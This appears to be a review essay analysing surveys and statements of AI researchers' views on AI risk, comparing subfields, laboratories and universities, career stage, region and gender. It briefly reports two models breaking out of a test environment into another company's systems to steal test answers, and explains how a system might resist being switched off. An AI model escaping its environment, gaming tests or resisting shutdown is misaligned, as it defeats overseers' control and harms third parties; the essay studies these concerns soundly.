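Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, and the resulting collection, *Interviews*, includes some results by research area. All but five of the interviewees were drawn at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates presented them with an argument central to AI safety, that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 accepted the argument at some point in the conversation.

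Fewer than half of the vision and language researchers accepted it, compared with more than 60% of those in reinforcement learning, robotics and interpretability. These groups are based on how the interviewees described their own work. The accompanying analysis also grouped the same people by their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and acceptance among vision and language researchers was again below half. But acceptance in "deep learning" was below half in the first grouping and 65% in the second, because the two methods put different people in that category.

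Many of the groups were tiny, and in a group of ten the standard error of such a percentage is about 16 points. One person assigned most of the tags and knew who had given each answer. People can also accept the argument without thinking a catastrophe is likely. Still, vision and language researchers were relatively sceptical under both ways of sorting, so they would be sensible groups to study in a larger survey.

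### People who work on catastrophic risk

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as ESPAI's median.

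Part of the gap comes from the question, which covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, not just AI. One attendee was thinking mostly of indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. Some would not count a future in which AI systems were in charge but human values still shaped events. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

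Self-selection probably accounts for much of the rest. People who consider the danger negligible rarely build a career on studying it and are unlikely to be invited to a summit about it. One critic within the field complained that the organisers had favoured people who shared their outlook, and an organiser accepted the point.

This selection would not have to be extreme to produce the summit's median of 25%, and it would not require anyone to have changed their mind. The top quarter of answers to ESPAI's general extinction question started at around 20%, so perhaps one AI researcher in five would say 25% or more. For the summit's median to reach 25%, half of the attendees had to say so. By the formula used earlier for non-response, that would happen if these more worried researchers were four times as likely as others to attend.

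But a fourfold difference can't explain why nobody at the summit answered below 5%. In ESPAI, 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, so even with fourfold selection, about 15 of the 59 attendees should have done the same. Either the selection against unworried people was much stronger, or the broader question raised the lowest answers, or people who work on these risks become more worried over time. A single poll isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

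Specialists in catastrophic risk don't always give such high numbers. Grace and colleagues summarise a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, in which 15 experts on existential risk gave a median probability of 4.75% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The two expert groups' uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The question was also narrower than the summit's, since it left out disempowerment and causes other than AI.

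The summit attendees' answers varied about as much as those of AI researchers in general, with a standard deviation of 24 points against 23 in ESPAI. If the two groups were of equal size and had answered the same question, group membership would explain only about 13% of the variation. Safety researchers differed from others to a similar degree in Field's small survey, where group membership explained about a fifth of the variation. Despite their high estimates, the summit attendees leaned slightly, on average, towards spending less on the danger of AI systems taking over by themselves, though 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power.

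### Present harms or future ones?

Many AI ethics researchers object to the attention that extinction risk receives. They disagree with AI safety researchers more about which harms to prioritize than about how likely each harm is.

There is hardly any survey evidence on what ethics researchers believe. Neither Michael and colleagues' paper nor the ESPAI preprint reports their answers separately. The analysis of Gates's interviews groups fairness, ethics and privacy with computer security, interpretability and long-term safety, and more than 80% of the people in that category accepted the argument about unintended goals. But none of those who described their own work as fairness, privacy or other near-term safety expected advanced general AI within 50 years. Ethics researchers might therefore accept the danger in principle but consider it remote, though this is a guess based on a handful of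 people.

One argument for putting present harms first is that the evidence for them is stronger. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, researchers can measure the bias, find the people affected and press the company to fix it. Estimates of extinction rest on a chain of argument about systems that don't exist yet. Regulators also have limited time, and work on hypothetical superintelligence leaves them less of it for inspecting hiring software. Many ethics researchers also think that talk of all-powerful machines flatters the companies that build them and shifts responsibility from people to software. The NLP researchers who objected to the word "decisions" made a similar complaint.

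Safety researchers reply that the scale of a harm matters as much as the quality of the evidence for it. With about eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. They also argue that the research has to come before the evidence, because nobody could learn from the mistake afterwards.

The 1% is the weak point in this calculation. If the true chance is 0.001%, the expected toll falls to 80,000, and no opinion survey can establish which figure is right. An ethics researcher can reasonably refuse to let such an uncertain number outweigh harms that are already happening. A safety researcher can answer that ignoring the danger requires confidence that the chance is tiny, which nobody has good grounds for.

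Much also depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. Tools for understanding why a model produced an answer could help with both, since they could expose a biased hiring program as well as a system pursuing the wrong goal. But the two do compete for parliamentary time, because an hour spent on one bill can't be spent on another.

Individual researchers, at least, often hold both concerns. Michael and colleagues looked for sets of answers that tended to go together. In one set, the belief that AGI is an important concern went with the beliefs that releasing easily misused systems is unethical and that the carbon footprint of large models is a major problem. This pattern explained only 5.5% of the variation in the data, but it is evidence against the idea that people must choose one concern over the other.

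ESPAI's respondents also combined the concerns of ethics and safety researchers. When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by how many respondents were extremely concerned, false information came first and worsening inequality fourth, while the two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals came seventh and tenth. The typical AI researcher therefore seems to rank harms much as ethics researchers do, though a large minority give extinction the kind of probability that worries safety researchers. Finding out whether people from the two communities write papers together requires data on co-authorship.

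### Why might subfields differ?

If vision and language researchers are harder to persuade than reinforcement learning researchers, there are several possible explanations, but the studies above tested none of them across subfields.

One possible explanation is that researchers work with different kinds of systems. Reinforcement learning researchers choose a reward and then watch the program find unintended ways to earn it, so the problem in the safety argument is a bigger version of a bug they already know. A vision researcher whose model mislabels a tumour sees a dangerous error, but not a system that pursues a goal. If this explanation is right, language researchers' views should have moved closer to those of reinforcement learning researchers since 2022, as language models increasingly act as agents.

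Another possibility is that specialists are less impressed by systems whose faults they know well. In 2022, only 17% of the NLP researchers thought scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Michael and colleagues found that people who thought a model trained only on text could understand language were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI, with a correlation of 0.42.

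But researchers can fear AI without being impressed by it. In the NLP survey, respondents who thought a catastrophe was plausible were more likely to have a low opinion of the field's research, including the view that most of it was scientifically dubious. Perhaps some of them were more afraid of an unreliable machine being put in charge of something dangerous than of a brilliant one. If so, knowing a system's faults could make a researcher worry more about catastrophe but less about superintelligence.

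Subfields' average views might also differ because of how many of their members work for companies or trained in a particular region, rather than because of their subject matter.

Researchers' opinions can also influence which subfield they choose. Students who start a doctorate in interpretability because they are worried about AI risk raise the average level of concern among interpretability researchers, even if the work itself changes no one's mind.

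## Do views differ between universities, companies and frontier laboratories?

In ESPAI's 2023 round, university and industry researchers gave the same median estimate of extinction-level risk, 5%. Field's survey also found little difference between the two groups with safety researchers excluded.

But in 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier laboratories asked for the means to slow AI down, and a few warned that the systems they build could kill everyone. This is compatible with the survey results, because frontier laboratories employ only a small part of what surveys call "industry".

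Equal medians are also weak evidence of equal opinions, because so many people answer exactly 5%. If 41% of academics and 49% of industry researchers had answered less than 5%, both medians could still have been 5%.

### What "industry" covers

An average for industry researchers can hide the views of frontier laboratory staff, because it combines people who train the most capable models with people who write software to spot cracked biscuits on a conveyor belt. Suppose 300 industry researchers answered the extinction question, and the 30 at frontier laboratories gave a mean of 30% while the other 270 gave a mean of 15%. The industry mean would be 16.5%, only 1.5 points higher than without the laboratories. With answers as spread out as ESPAI's, the standard error for 300 people is about 1.3 points, so nobody could tell from the industry mean that laboratory staff gave, on average, twice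 the probability that the others did.

ESPAI probably misses many staff at frontier laboratories, because it invites only people who publish and the laboratories keep much of their work secret.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a similar weakness, because it also treats industry as a single category. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and asks the same computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists for new forecasts at intervals. The first results, from late 2025, showed no systematic differences between the four groups. The panel mostly forecasts AI's progress and effects, so the results are evidence about timing more than about danger.

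Critics have objected to the format of one of the panel's main questions. The question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asks panellists what share of the panel will later choose each description as the best match for events. The answers are easy to mistake for probabilities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to see it differently, should answer 80% for moderate progress, not 100%. All four groups answered in the same format, though, so the problem affects the forecasts more than the comparison between groups.

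An older survey suggests that researchers also distinguish between companies. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML how much they trusted various institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest. The respondents had high trust in scientific and international organisations and moderate trust in most Western technology companies, but little trust in Facebook (now Meta), Chinese technology companies and national militaries. These answers predate ChatGPT and most of today's frontier laboratories, so they are weak evidence of current opinion. But such trust may affect where worried researchers choose to work.

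### Twenty-five interviews about automating AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the closest comparison of universities with frontier laboratories. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviews covered AI systems that do AI research, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

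The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven of them had written relevant papers, eight had taken part in conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. Seven worked at frontier laboratories and four used to. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The team had chosen the academics mostly for their interest in the subject, so they may well have been more open to it than their colleagues.

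The groups' views of the danger overlapped a good deal. Twenty of the 25 interviewees, including at least four of the nine academics, called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought this automation would make every other danger arrive sooner. But 16 interviewees were sceptical of explosive growth on technical grounds, and since only nine of the 25 were academics, at least seven of the sceptics worked outside universities.

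Laboratory and university researchers differed more over how hard it would be to automate research. Most of the laboratory staff saw a fairly clear path, with models that are good at programming gradually taking over more of the work. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one laboratory researcher expected change to be gradual and visible.

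The groups differed most in how much they talked about AI risk. Everyone at a frontier laboratory described regular discussions at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these. Academics often said they had given the subject limited thought. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised it in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

But people can find an idea plausible even if they rarely discuss it. In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues put a similar argument to 299 respondents: if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. If these respondents reflect the wider profession, the silence that interviewees described in universities may owe more to academic norms about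 what to discuss than to disbelief.

The way the team sorted the answers makes the contrast less certain. Field developed the categories alone, so there is no measure of whether a second person would have sorted the interviews the same way. For the charts that compare employers, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify each transcript. The example prompt tells Claude what type of organisation the interviewee worked for. This could bias the study's main comparison, which is between types of organisation, because a coder who expects laboratory staff to be confident may read an ambiguous answer as confidence.

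One of the paper's counts also differs between the abstract and the results. In the abstract, 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep the most advanced research systems increasingly for internal use. In the results, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this, and six more gave mixed answers. Both figures may be defensible, but they show how much the count depends on how a coder classifies mixed answers.

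The groups are also very small. Even if six of seven laboratory researchers and three of nine academics had seen a clear path, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The interviews are better evidence of each side's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*?

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement on controlling the pace of automated AI development, has many more signatories. They warn that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask for government help because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

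The list grew quickly, from 1,134 names on the day of publication to 1,171 and eventually 1,386. The table divides the first day's signatures by employer.

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July 2026 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The more than a thousand signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are not all AI researchers. They include recruiters, sales staff, a lawyer and a labour economist. The most common title on the list is "member of technical staff", which laboratories use for both researchers and engineers, and many people gave no title. Senior signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

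The executives' signatures affect how the others should be interpreted. An Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the head of the company, which takes less courage than dissent and might even help their career. The executives' support may also explain why so many employees heard about the statement.

Of the first day's signatories, 267 (24%) stayed anonymous. By a rough count, about three in ten did so at Google and just over two in ten elsewhere. Google's staff may have felt less free to sign openly, or had less reason to expect their colleagues to approve.

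To convert these totals into shares of each company's staff, we need to know how many people could have signed. Anthropic had at least 1,334 employees in August, since that many answered a company survey. If its workforce was about as large in July, the 533 signatures came from at most 40% of its staff. If it had 5,000 employees, the share was about 11%. Google's share depends even more on which employees are counted. Its 191 signatures would be 0.1% of a workforce of 190,000 but about 4% of a research laboratory of 5,000.

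A larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at Google as a whole, on any plausible figures. The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is much less certain, because OpenAI's 330 signatures would represent roughly the same share of its staff if it had three-fifths as many employees as Anthropic.

Signatories also wanted different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). But Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, commented on the statement that people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, signed partly to make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, a purpose that has little to do with measuring opinion.

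The timing may also have mattered, since some people who signed the statement in July might not have done so in May. Shortly before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan reports that the incident caused alarm inside the laboratories.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

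In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results, shows that staff expected much faster progress than the public. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then.

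If the groups of Anthropic staff and members of the general public were the same size, group membership would explain about 30% of the variation in answers to the Nobel question, compared with 1% for university and industry researchers in Field's survey. But because the comparison is with the general public, the gap combines the effect of working at Anthropic with the effect of working in AI at all. University researchers might have answered much like Anthropic staff.

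Staff and US workers who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. They therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about how that would affect unemployment.

Experience with AI may explain some of the difference in views. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% at Anthropic. Much of the company's work is programming, which AI does unusually well, so its staff may be generalising from a job that is easier to automate than most. Or they may be getting time savings that other workers will get later.

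The main findings concern abilities, productivity and jobs, not catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to win Nobel prizes by 2030 might welcome this or fear it.

### The warnings of September 2026

Some laboratory staff have been explicit about the danger. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, announced his resignation on 8 September, according to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026). Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

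Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon within hours. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

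Hubinger's estimate seems less unusual when compared with ESPAI, as Nolan points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). The median answer to ESPAI's question about losing control of advanced AI was also 10%, but that question had no deadline. A risk of 10% in every decade would compound to about 65% over a century. Hubinger may well expect most of the danger to come in the next few years, which would make the two estimates closer than that calculation suggests, though still not the same.

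These warnings are good evidence that some informed people at Anthropic hold such views sincerely enough to state them under their own names. They add little evidence about how many people hold them, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed the July statement and were already counted there. Hubinger and Marks also lead safety teams, and people who work on catastrophic risk give high estimates outside the companies too.

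Axios spoke to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly worried. This is broader evidence than three social media posts, but reporters don't choose their sources at random, and worried employees have more reason to talk to them.

Marks's remark linking seniority with worry is consistent with Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But Marks gave no figures. Senior staff may also have joined earlier, when Anthropic was a small company for people who were afraid of AI. If so, they would be more worried than junior staff even if promotion and access to secrets had changed no one's opinion.

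### Why laboratory staff might differ

The simplest explanation is that frontier laboratories attract people who already take powerful AI seriously. Some interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for these laboratories. People can believe in powerful AI without fearing it, but Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as founded on the fear that AI could end humanity.

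Trust in companies also affects where researchers choose to work. Coxon describes a common argument at Anthropic that the company should develop advanced AI before its rivals because none of them would behave as responsibly. For someone who accepts this, the danger of AI is a reason to join. An equally worried researcher who trusts no company might stay at a university. Researchers at the laboratory and the university would then differ more in how much they trust companies than in how much they fear AI.

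Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well and that OpenAI's had not absorbed them. That impression also favours selection, or at least company culture, as an explanation. Both companies build frontier models and were preparing to sell shares to the public. If access to advanced systems or financial interest determined people's views, the two staffs should have had similar views. Coxon is only one person, though, and presumably preferred Anthropic, having moved there from OpenAI.

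Laboratory staff also use models months before release and know about failures that the companies haven't disclosed. One interviewee said that staff had watched a series of confident objections to rapid progress prove wrong. Axios argues that it would be reckless to dismiss people with this access.

Private information better explains views about how soon advanced AI will arrive than views about how dangerous it will be. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, ESPAI's respondents expected advanced AI much sooner, but their median estimate of the danger did not change. Learning that a model had broken into another company might have a different effect, because it is evidence about whether people can control models as well as what models can do. If such incidents explain laboratory staff's worry, academics should become more worried as the companies disclose them.

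Some critics think the warnings are marketing. They argue that a company that calls its product powerful enough to destroy the world makes the product sound valuable and invites regulation that only large companies could afford to follow. Anthropic was weeks away from a planned stock market listing when Hubinger wrote about extinction.

This theory has some force when the speaker is a chief executive. It is less convincing for employees, whose shares would lose value if governments stopped the company from training new models, or if customers and investors took the warnings literally. Coxon also accused Anthropic of irresponsibility and urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down, which would be an unlikely way to promote the company. Financial interest more clearly encourages staff to exaggerate what AI will soon be able to do, and some of the more sceptical interviewees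 accused the laboratories of this. It also gives staff a reason to believe that their own company is the safe one.

Academics also face such pressures. One laboratory researcher thought university departments avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem to know too little.

These pressures affect what people say as well as what they believe. Laboratory leaders encourage talk about losing control of AI, while academics risk ridicule for it, so the two groups could differ widely in interviews and public statements even if their private opinions are similar. Company employees may also be freer to say that the technology is dangerous than to say that their employer is handling it badly. Hubinger and Marks could call AI a threat to humanity and stay in their jobs, but Coxon resigned before accusing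 Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

Academics and industry researchers answered ESPAI in private and gave the same median. This could mean that the two groups differ more in what they are willing to say publicly than in what they think. The result is equally consistent with laboratory staff being more worried but too few in the sample for the difference to show.

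## Do career stage, region and gender matter?

The best-documented differences are between regions, but they are mostly in when researchers expect advanced AI and much less in how dangerous they think it is. In ESPAI's 2023 round, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Researchers who had spent many years in their field were somewhat less worried than newcomers, and women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, than men did. The findings on experience and gender may rest on very few people.

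The figures cover researchers who published in 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so the figures include almost nobody who entered the field because of it.

### Seniority

AI Impacts looked at seniority because senior researchers might be too busy to answer surveys. Authors with more than 1,000 citations responded at only 69% of the base rate. To see whether this skewed the results, it calculated what share of each group gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents, the share was 57.8%.

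| Measure of seniority | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
| Started doctorate | by 2018: 58.8% | by 2013: 58.5% | by 2003: 54.7% |
| Time in current field | 5 years or more: 54.4% | 10 years or more: 51.4% | 20 years or more: 48.0% |

AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect. That is right for its own purpose, because researchers with more than 1,000 citations answered much like everyone else, and a higher response rate among them would hardly have changed the total. But the figures fall steadily as time in the field increases, and they understate the gap between veterans and newcomers because the groups overlap. A researcher with 20 years in the field also counts towards the figures for five and ten years and the total.

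We can roughly estimate the share of newcomers, those with less than five years' experience, who gave at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If half of the respondents therefore had at least five years' experience, and 54.4% of that group gave at least a 5% chance, the share among newcomers must have been about 61% to produce the total of 57.8%. That is about 13 points higher than among people with 20 years' experience. Even so, dividing respondents at the five-year mark explains only about 0.5% of the variation in who gave at least a 5% chance.

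The 13-point difference could be due to chance, depending on how many veterans answered, which the table doesn't show. In a related analysis of timing, Grace and colleagues divided respondents by time in the field into four groups of 36 to 65 members each. If the 20-year group had 50 members, its 48% figure would have a standard error of 7 points, and its difference from the total could easily be chance. With 150 members, the standard error would be 4 points, and chance would be a less likely explanation.

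It is also odd that citations and doctorate dates show so little when time in the field shows a steady decline. This may be because researchers change fields. A professor who moved from robotics to language models in 2020 is senior by citations and doctorate date, but a newcomer by time in the field. People with 20 years in one field never moved, and many of them may work in older branches of AI that recent progress has affected less. If so, the decline in the table would reflect a difference between subfields.

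Samuel Marks said that Anthropic's more senior employees were more worried, but seniority within a company differs from career stage, because someone can be senior at Anthropic after five years.

### Experience, generation or departure

If veterans really are less worried, there are at least two possible reasons. Experience may have changed their minds (an age effect). Someone who has watched several waves of excitement about AI end in disappointment might discount the latest warnings. Or they may have thought this way since they trained (a cohort effect). A student in 2003 trained when programs struggled to tell a cat from a dog, while a student in 2020 could read passable essays by a language model.

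The remaining possibility is a survival effect, in which nobody changes their mind but people with certain views leave. Suppose 100 researchers enter a field, and 61 of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more while 39 put it lower. Over 20 years, half of the less worried researchers stay, but only 30% of the more worried do. About 18 more worried and 20 less worried researchers remain, so the more worried share falls from 61% to 48%, as in the table.

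Researchers can leave their field without leaving AI research. A vision researcher who becomes worried and switches to AI safety, for example, starts again at zero years in the new field. Such switches would make worried people more common among newcomers, and a large difference in departures is less surprising if it includes them than if everyone who left had given up AI research.

Departures could also raise the average level of worry among the researchers who remain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, as one would expect if the doubters find other work. Researchers can be optimistic about AI's potential and still worry about its safety. People who think AI will never achieve much have little reason to fear it, so their departure should raise the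 average.

Separating the effect of experience from that of generation requires several rounds of the same survey, because everyone who had 20 years' experience in 2023 started around 2003. If people with 20 years' experience are less worried than newcomers in every round, experience is the more likely cause. If people who started around 2003 stand out in every round, even in 2016, when they had only 13 years' experience, the cause is more likely to be their generation. ESPAI has asked about extremely bad outcomes in nearly the same words since 2016, so the comparison is possible in principle, although dividing the 352 respondents of 2016 by experience would leave small groups. The effect of people leaving the field is harder to test, because it requires answers from people who no longer publish in it.

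Events can also change opinion across the whole field at once. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of ESPAI respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Many of the same people could have answered both times, and 14 months is too short for a generational change. The drop is about as large as the gap in the table between the 20-year veterans and the average respondent, though the table uses a different threshold.

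### First degrees in Asia

Grace and colleagues compared the answers of 624 respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. The Asian group expected human-level AI significantly sooner than the North American group in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Asking for a year instead of a probability makes a difference of 17 years, compared with 11 for region, but respondents were given a wording at random, so the wording can't have caused the regional gap.

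The evidence on danger is less clear. The Asian group's median estimate of extinction-level risk was 10%, compared with 5% for the North American and European groups. But on the question about long-run outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region. The Asian group was also more hopeful than the North American group. Its median was 15% rather than 10% for "extremely good" outcomes, and 10% rather than 15% for outcomes that were bad on balance.

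Because so many people give round numbers, a small shift in answers can double the median. The median also rose from 5% to 10% between ESPAI's general extinction question and its question about losing control of AI, but the share of respondents who gave 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. If the regions' answers were distributed in a similar way, a difference of four percentage points in that share could account for the whole regional gap.

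The regional gap in expected timing doesn't readily explain the gap in perceived risk either. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 and someone who expects it in 2051 should give similar answers to a question about extinction that sets no deadline, unless the first person also thinks the earlier date leaves too little time to prepare.

People who studied in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate. Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that a perfectly representative survey would therefore have shown respondents expecting AI sooner and considering it riskier. She is right about the direction, but the effect is small. The Asian group made up 39% of those compared by region and would have made up about 46% if it had responded at the base rate. Because the gap between the groups is 11 years, this correction moves the average date by less than a year.

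A survey that recruited very few people from Asia would be less accurate. Only 8% of the language researchers surveyed by Michael and colleagues were in the Asia-Pacific region. If ESPAI's sample had included as small a share of people with Asian degrees, its expected date for human-level AI would have been about three years later.

### What a first degree can stand for

Researchers' views on AI risk are less likely to have influenced where they took their first degree than their employer or current country. Most people choose where to study at about 18, long before they have a professional opinion about AI, whereas a researcher may join Anthropic because they are already worried about AI risk.

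Where researchers took their first degree is a poor guide to where they are now. A researcher with a first degree from Delhi, a doctorate from Toronto and a job in London counts as Asian in ESPAI, and so does one who has never left Beijing. Both should show the difference in attitudes if it comes from schooling or family background, but only the second should if it comes from national politics, local newspapers or the attitudes of colleagues. Comparing Asian-educated researchers who moved abroad with those who stayed would help distinguish these explanations.

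"Asia" also combines countries with very different universities, industries and governments, so the average across 624 people might reflect a large difference in China and none in India or Japan, or the reverse.

Researchers in different regions may also differ in age, subfield and employer. If AI research has grown faster in Asia than elsewhere, for example, researchers there will be younger on average, and an apparent effect of region could be an effect of age. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI, which is some evidence against this explanation, though those groups were small.

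Respondents from different places may also use the scale differently. If people in one region tend to give higher probabilities to unlikely outcomes, they will report higher chances of both extinction and an extremely good future without being more frightened or more hopeful. This could explain why the Asian group's medians are higher for extinction and extremely good outcomes, but not why its median for extremely bad outcomes is no different.

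### Women's answers

AI Impacts compared random samples of 369 people who answered its 2023 survey and 589 who didn't, guessing each person's gender from public information. Women made up about a tenth of each sample, but in the journal version they were only 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In the preprint, the 66% is women's response rate relative to the base rate, which is slightly different. With 15% of people responding overall, the journal version's figure implies that women responded at about 70% of the base rate.

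Grace and colleagues report that women generally expected less extreme outcomes, whether positive or negative. This doesn't mean they were less worried overall. One researcher might give a 20% chance to an extremely good future and 10% to an extremely bad one, while another gives 10% and 5%. The second is less afraid of extinction but also less hopeful, and may consider moderately bad outcomes more likely. The two could get the same score on a scale from optimist to pessimist.

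About 37 of the 369 respondents were women. Some of the guesses about gender were presumably wrong, which would make men and women look more alike than they are. Whatever the true difference, it can't have affected ESPAI's overall results much. If women make up 10% of respondents but would make up about 14% with equal response rates, correcting for this would shift the overall mean by less than half a point, even if men's and women's average estimates differed by ten points.

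### How easily chance produces a difference

Grace and colleagues tested whether five characteristics (gender, region, doctorate date, citations and employer) were linked to respondents' views on when human-level AI would arrive and how it would turn out. The second question has five parts, so there are six answers to compare and 30 possible tests.

By the usual standard, a test counts as significant if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. If none of the five characteristics made any difference, 30 tests would still produce 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 significant results on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

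1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

and the chance of at least two would be 45%. The five parts of the outcome question aren't independent, because they have to add up to 100%, and the researchers may have run fewer than 30 tests. But they mention only two characteristics with clear associations, region and gender, and a couple of significant results is not much more than chance would be expected to produce.

Small groups add to the problem because the differences that reach statistical significance in them tend to be exaggerated. With 37 women and 332 men, and answers as spread out as those to the extinction question, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so only a gap of 8 points or more would be significant. If the true gap were 2 points, it would usually go undetected, and any significant result would be at least four times the true size.

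The regional gap in timing passes this test easily. If only chance were at work, the probability of a significant difference in one round and another in the same direction in each of the next two would be 0.05 × 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 32,000. A bias that recurs in every round could still explain the gap, for example if enthusiasts in Asia respond more often than enthusiasts elsewhere.

Region therefore has the strongest evidence of the three, but only for claims about timing. The link between region and extinction-level risk appears on one question but not on a similar one, so it is about as doubtful as the effect of career stage. Career stage shows a clear trend on one measure out of three, in groups of unknown size. The evidence on gender is the weakest because it depends on about 37 women whose gender the researchers had to guess. Michael and colleagues found no strong correlation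 between any demographic category and any answer in their survey, so none of these differences is likely to be large.

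## Does familiarity with the arguments explain the differences?

If some groups of researchers know the arguments for extinction-level risk better than others, that alone could make them more worried, since people can't be convinced by arguments they have never come across. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

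Researchers who know the subject tend to be slightly more worried, though the difference may come largely from people who chose AI safety as a career. Hearing the arguments makes some newcomers more worried but barely changes the views of well-informed sceptics.

### What Field's respondents knew

Field emailed about 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. The 111 who replied, about 10%, rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety.

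One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. A system that schedules trains and one that designs drugs would both benefit from more computing power, and neither can finish its job if someone switches it off. If the prediction is right, a system might resist being switched off even though nobody trained it to.

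| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals | 63% |
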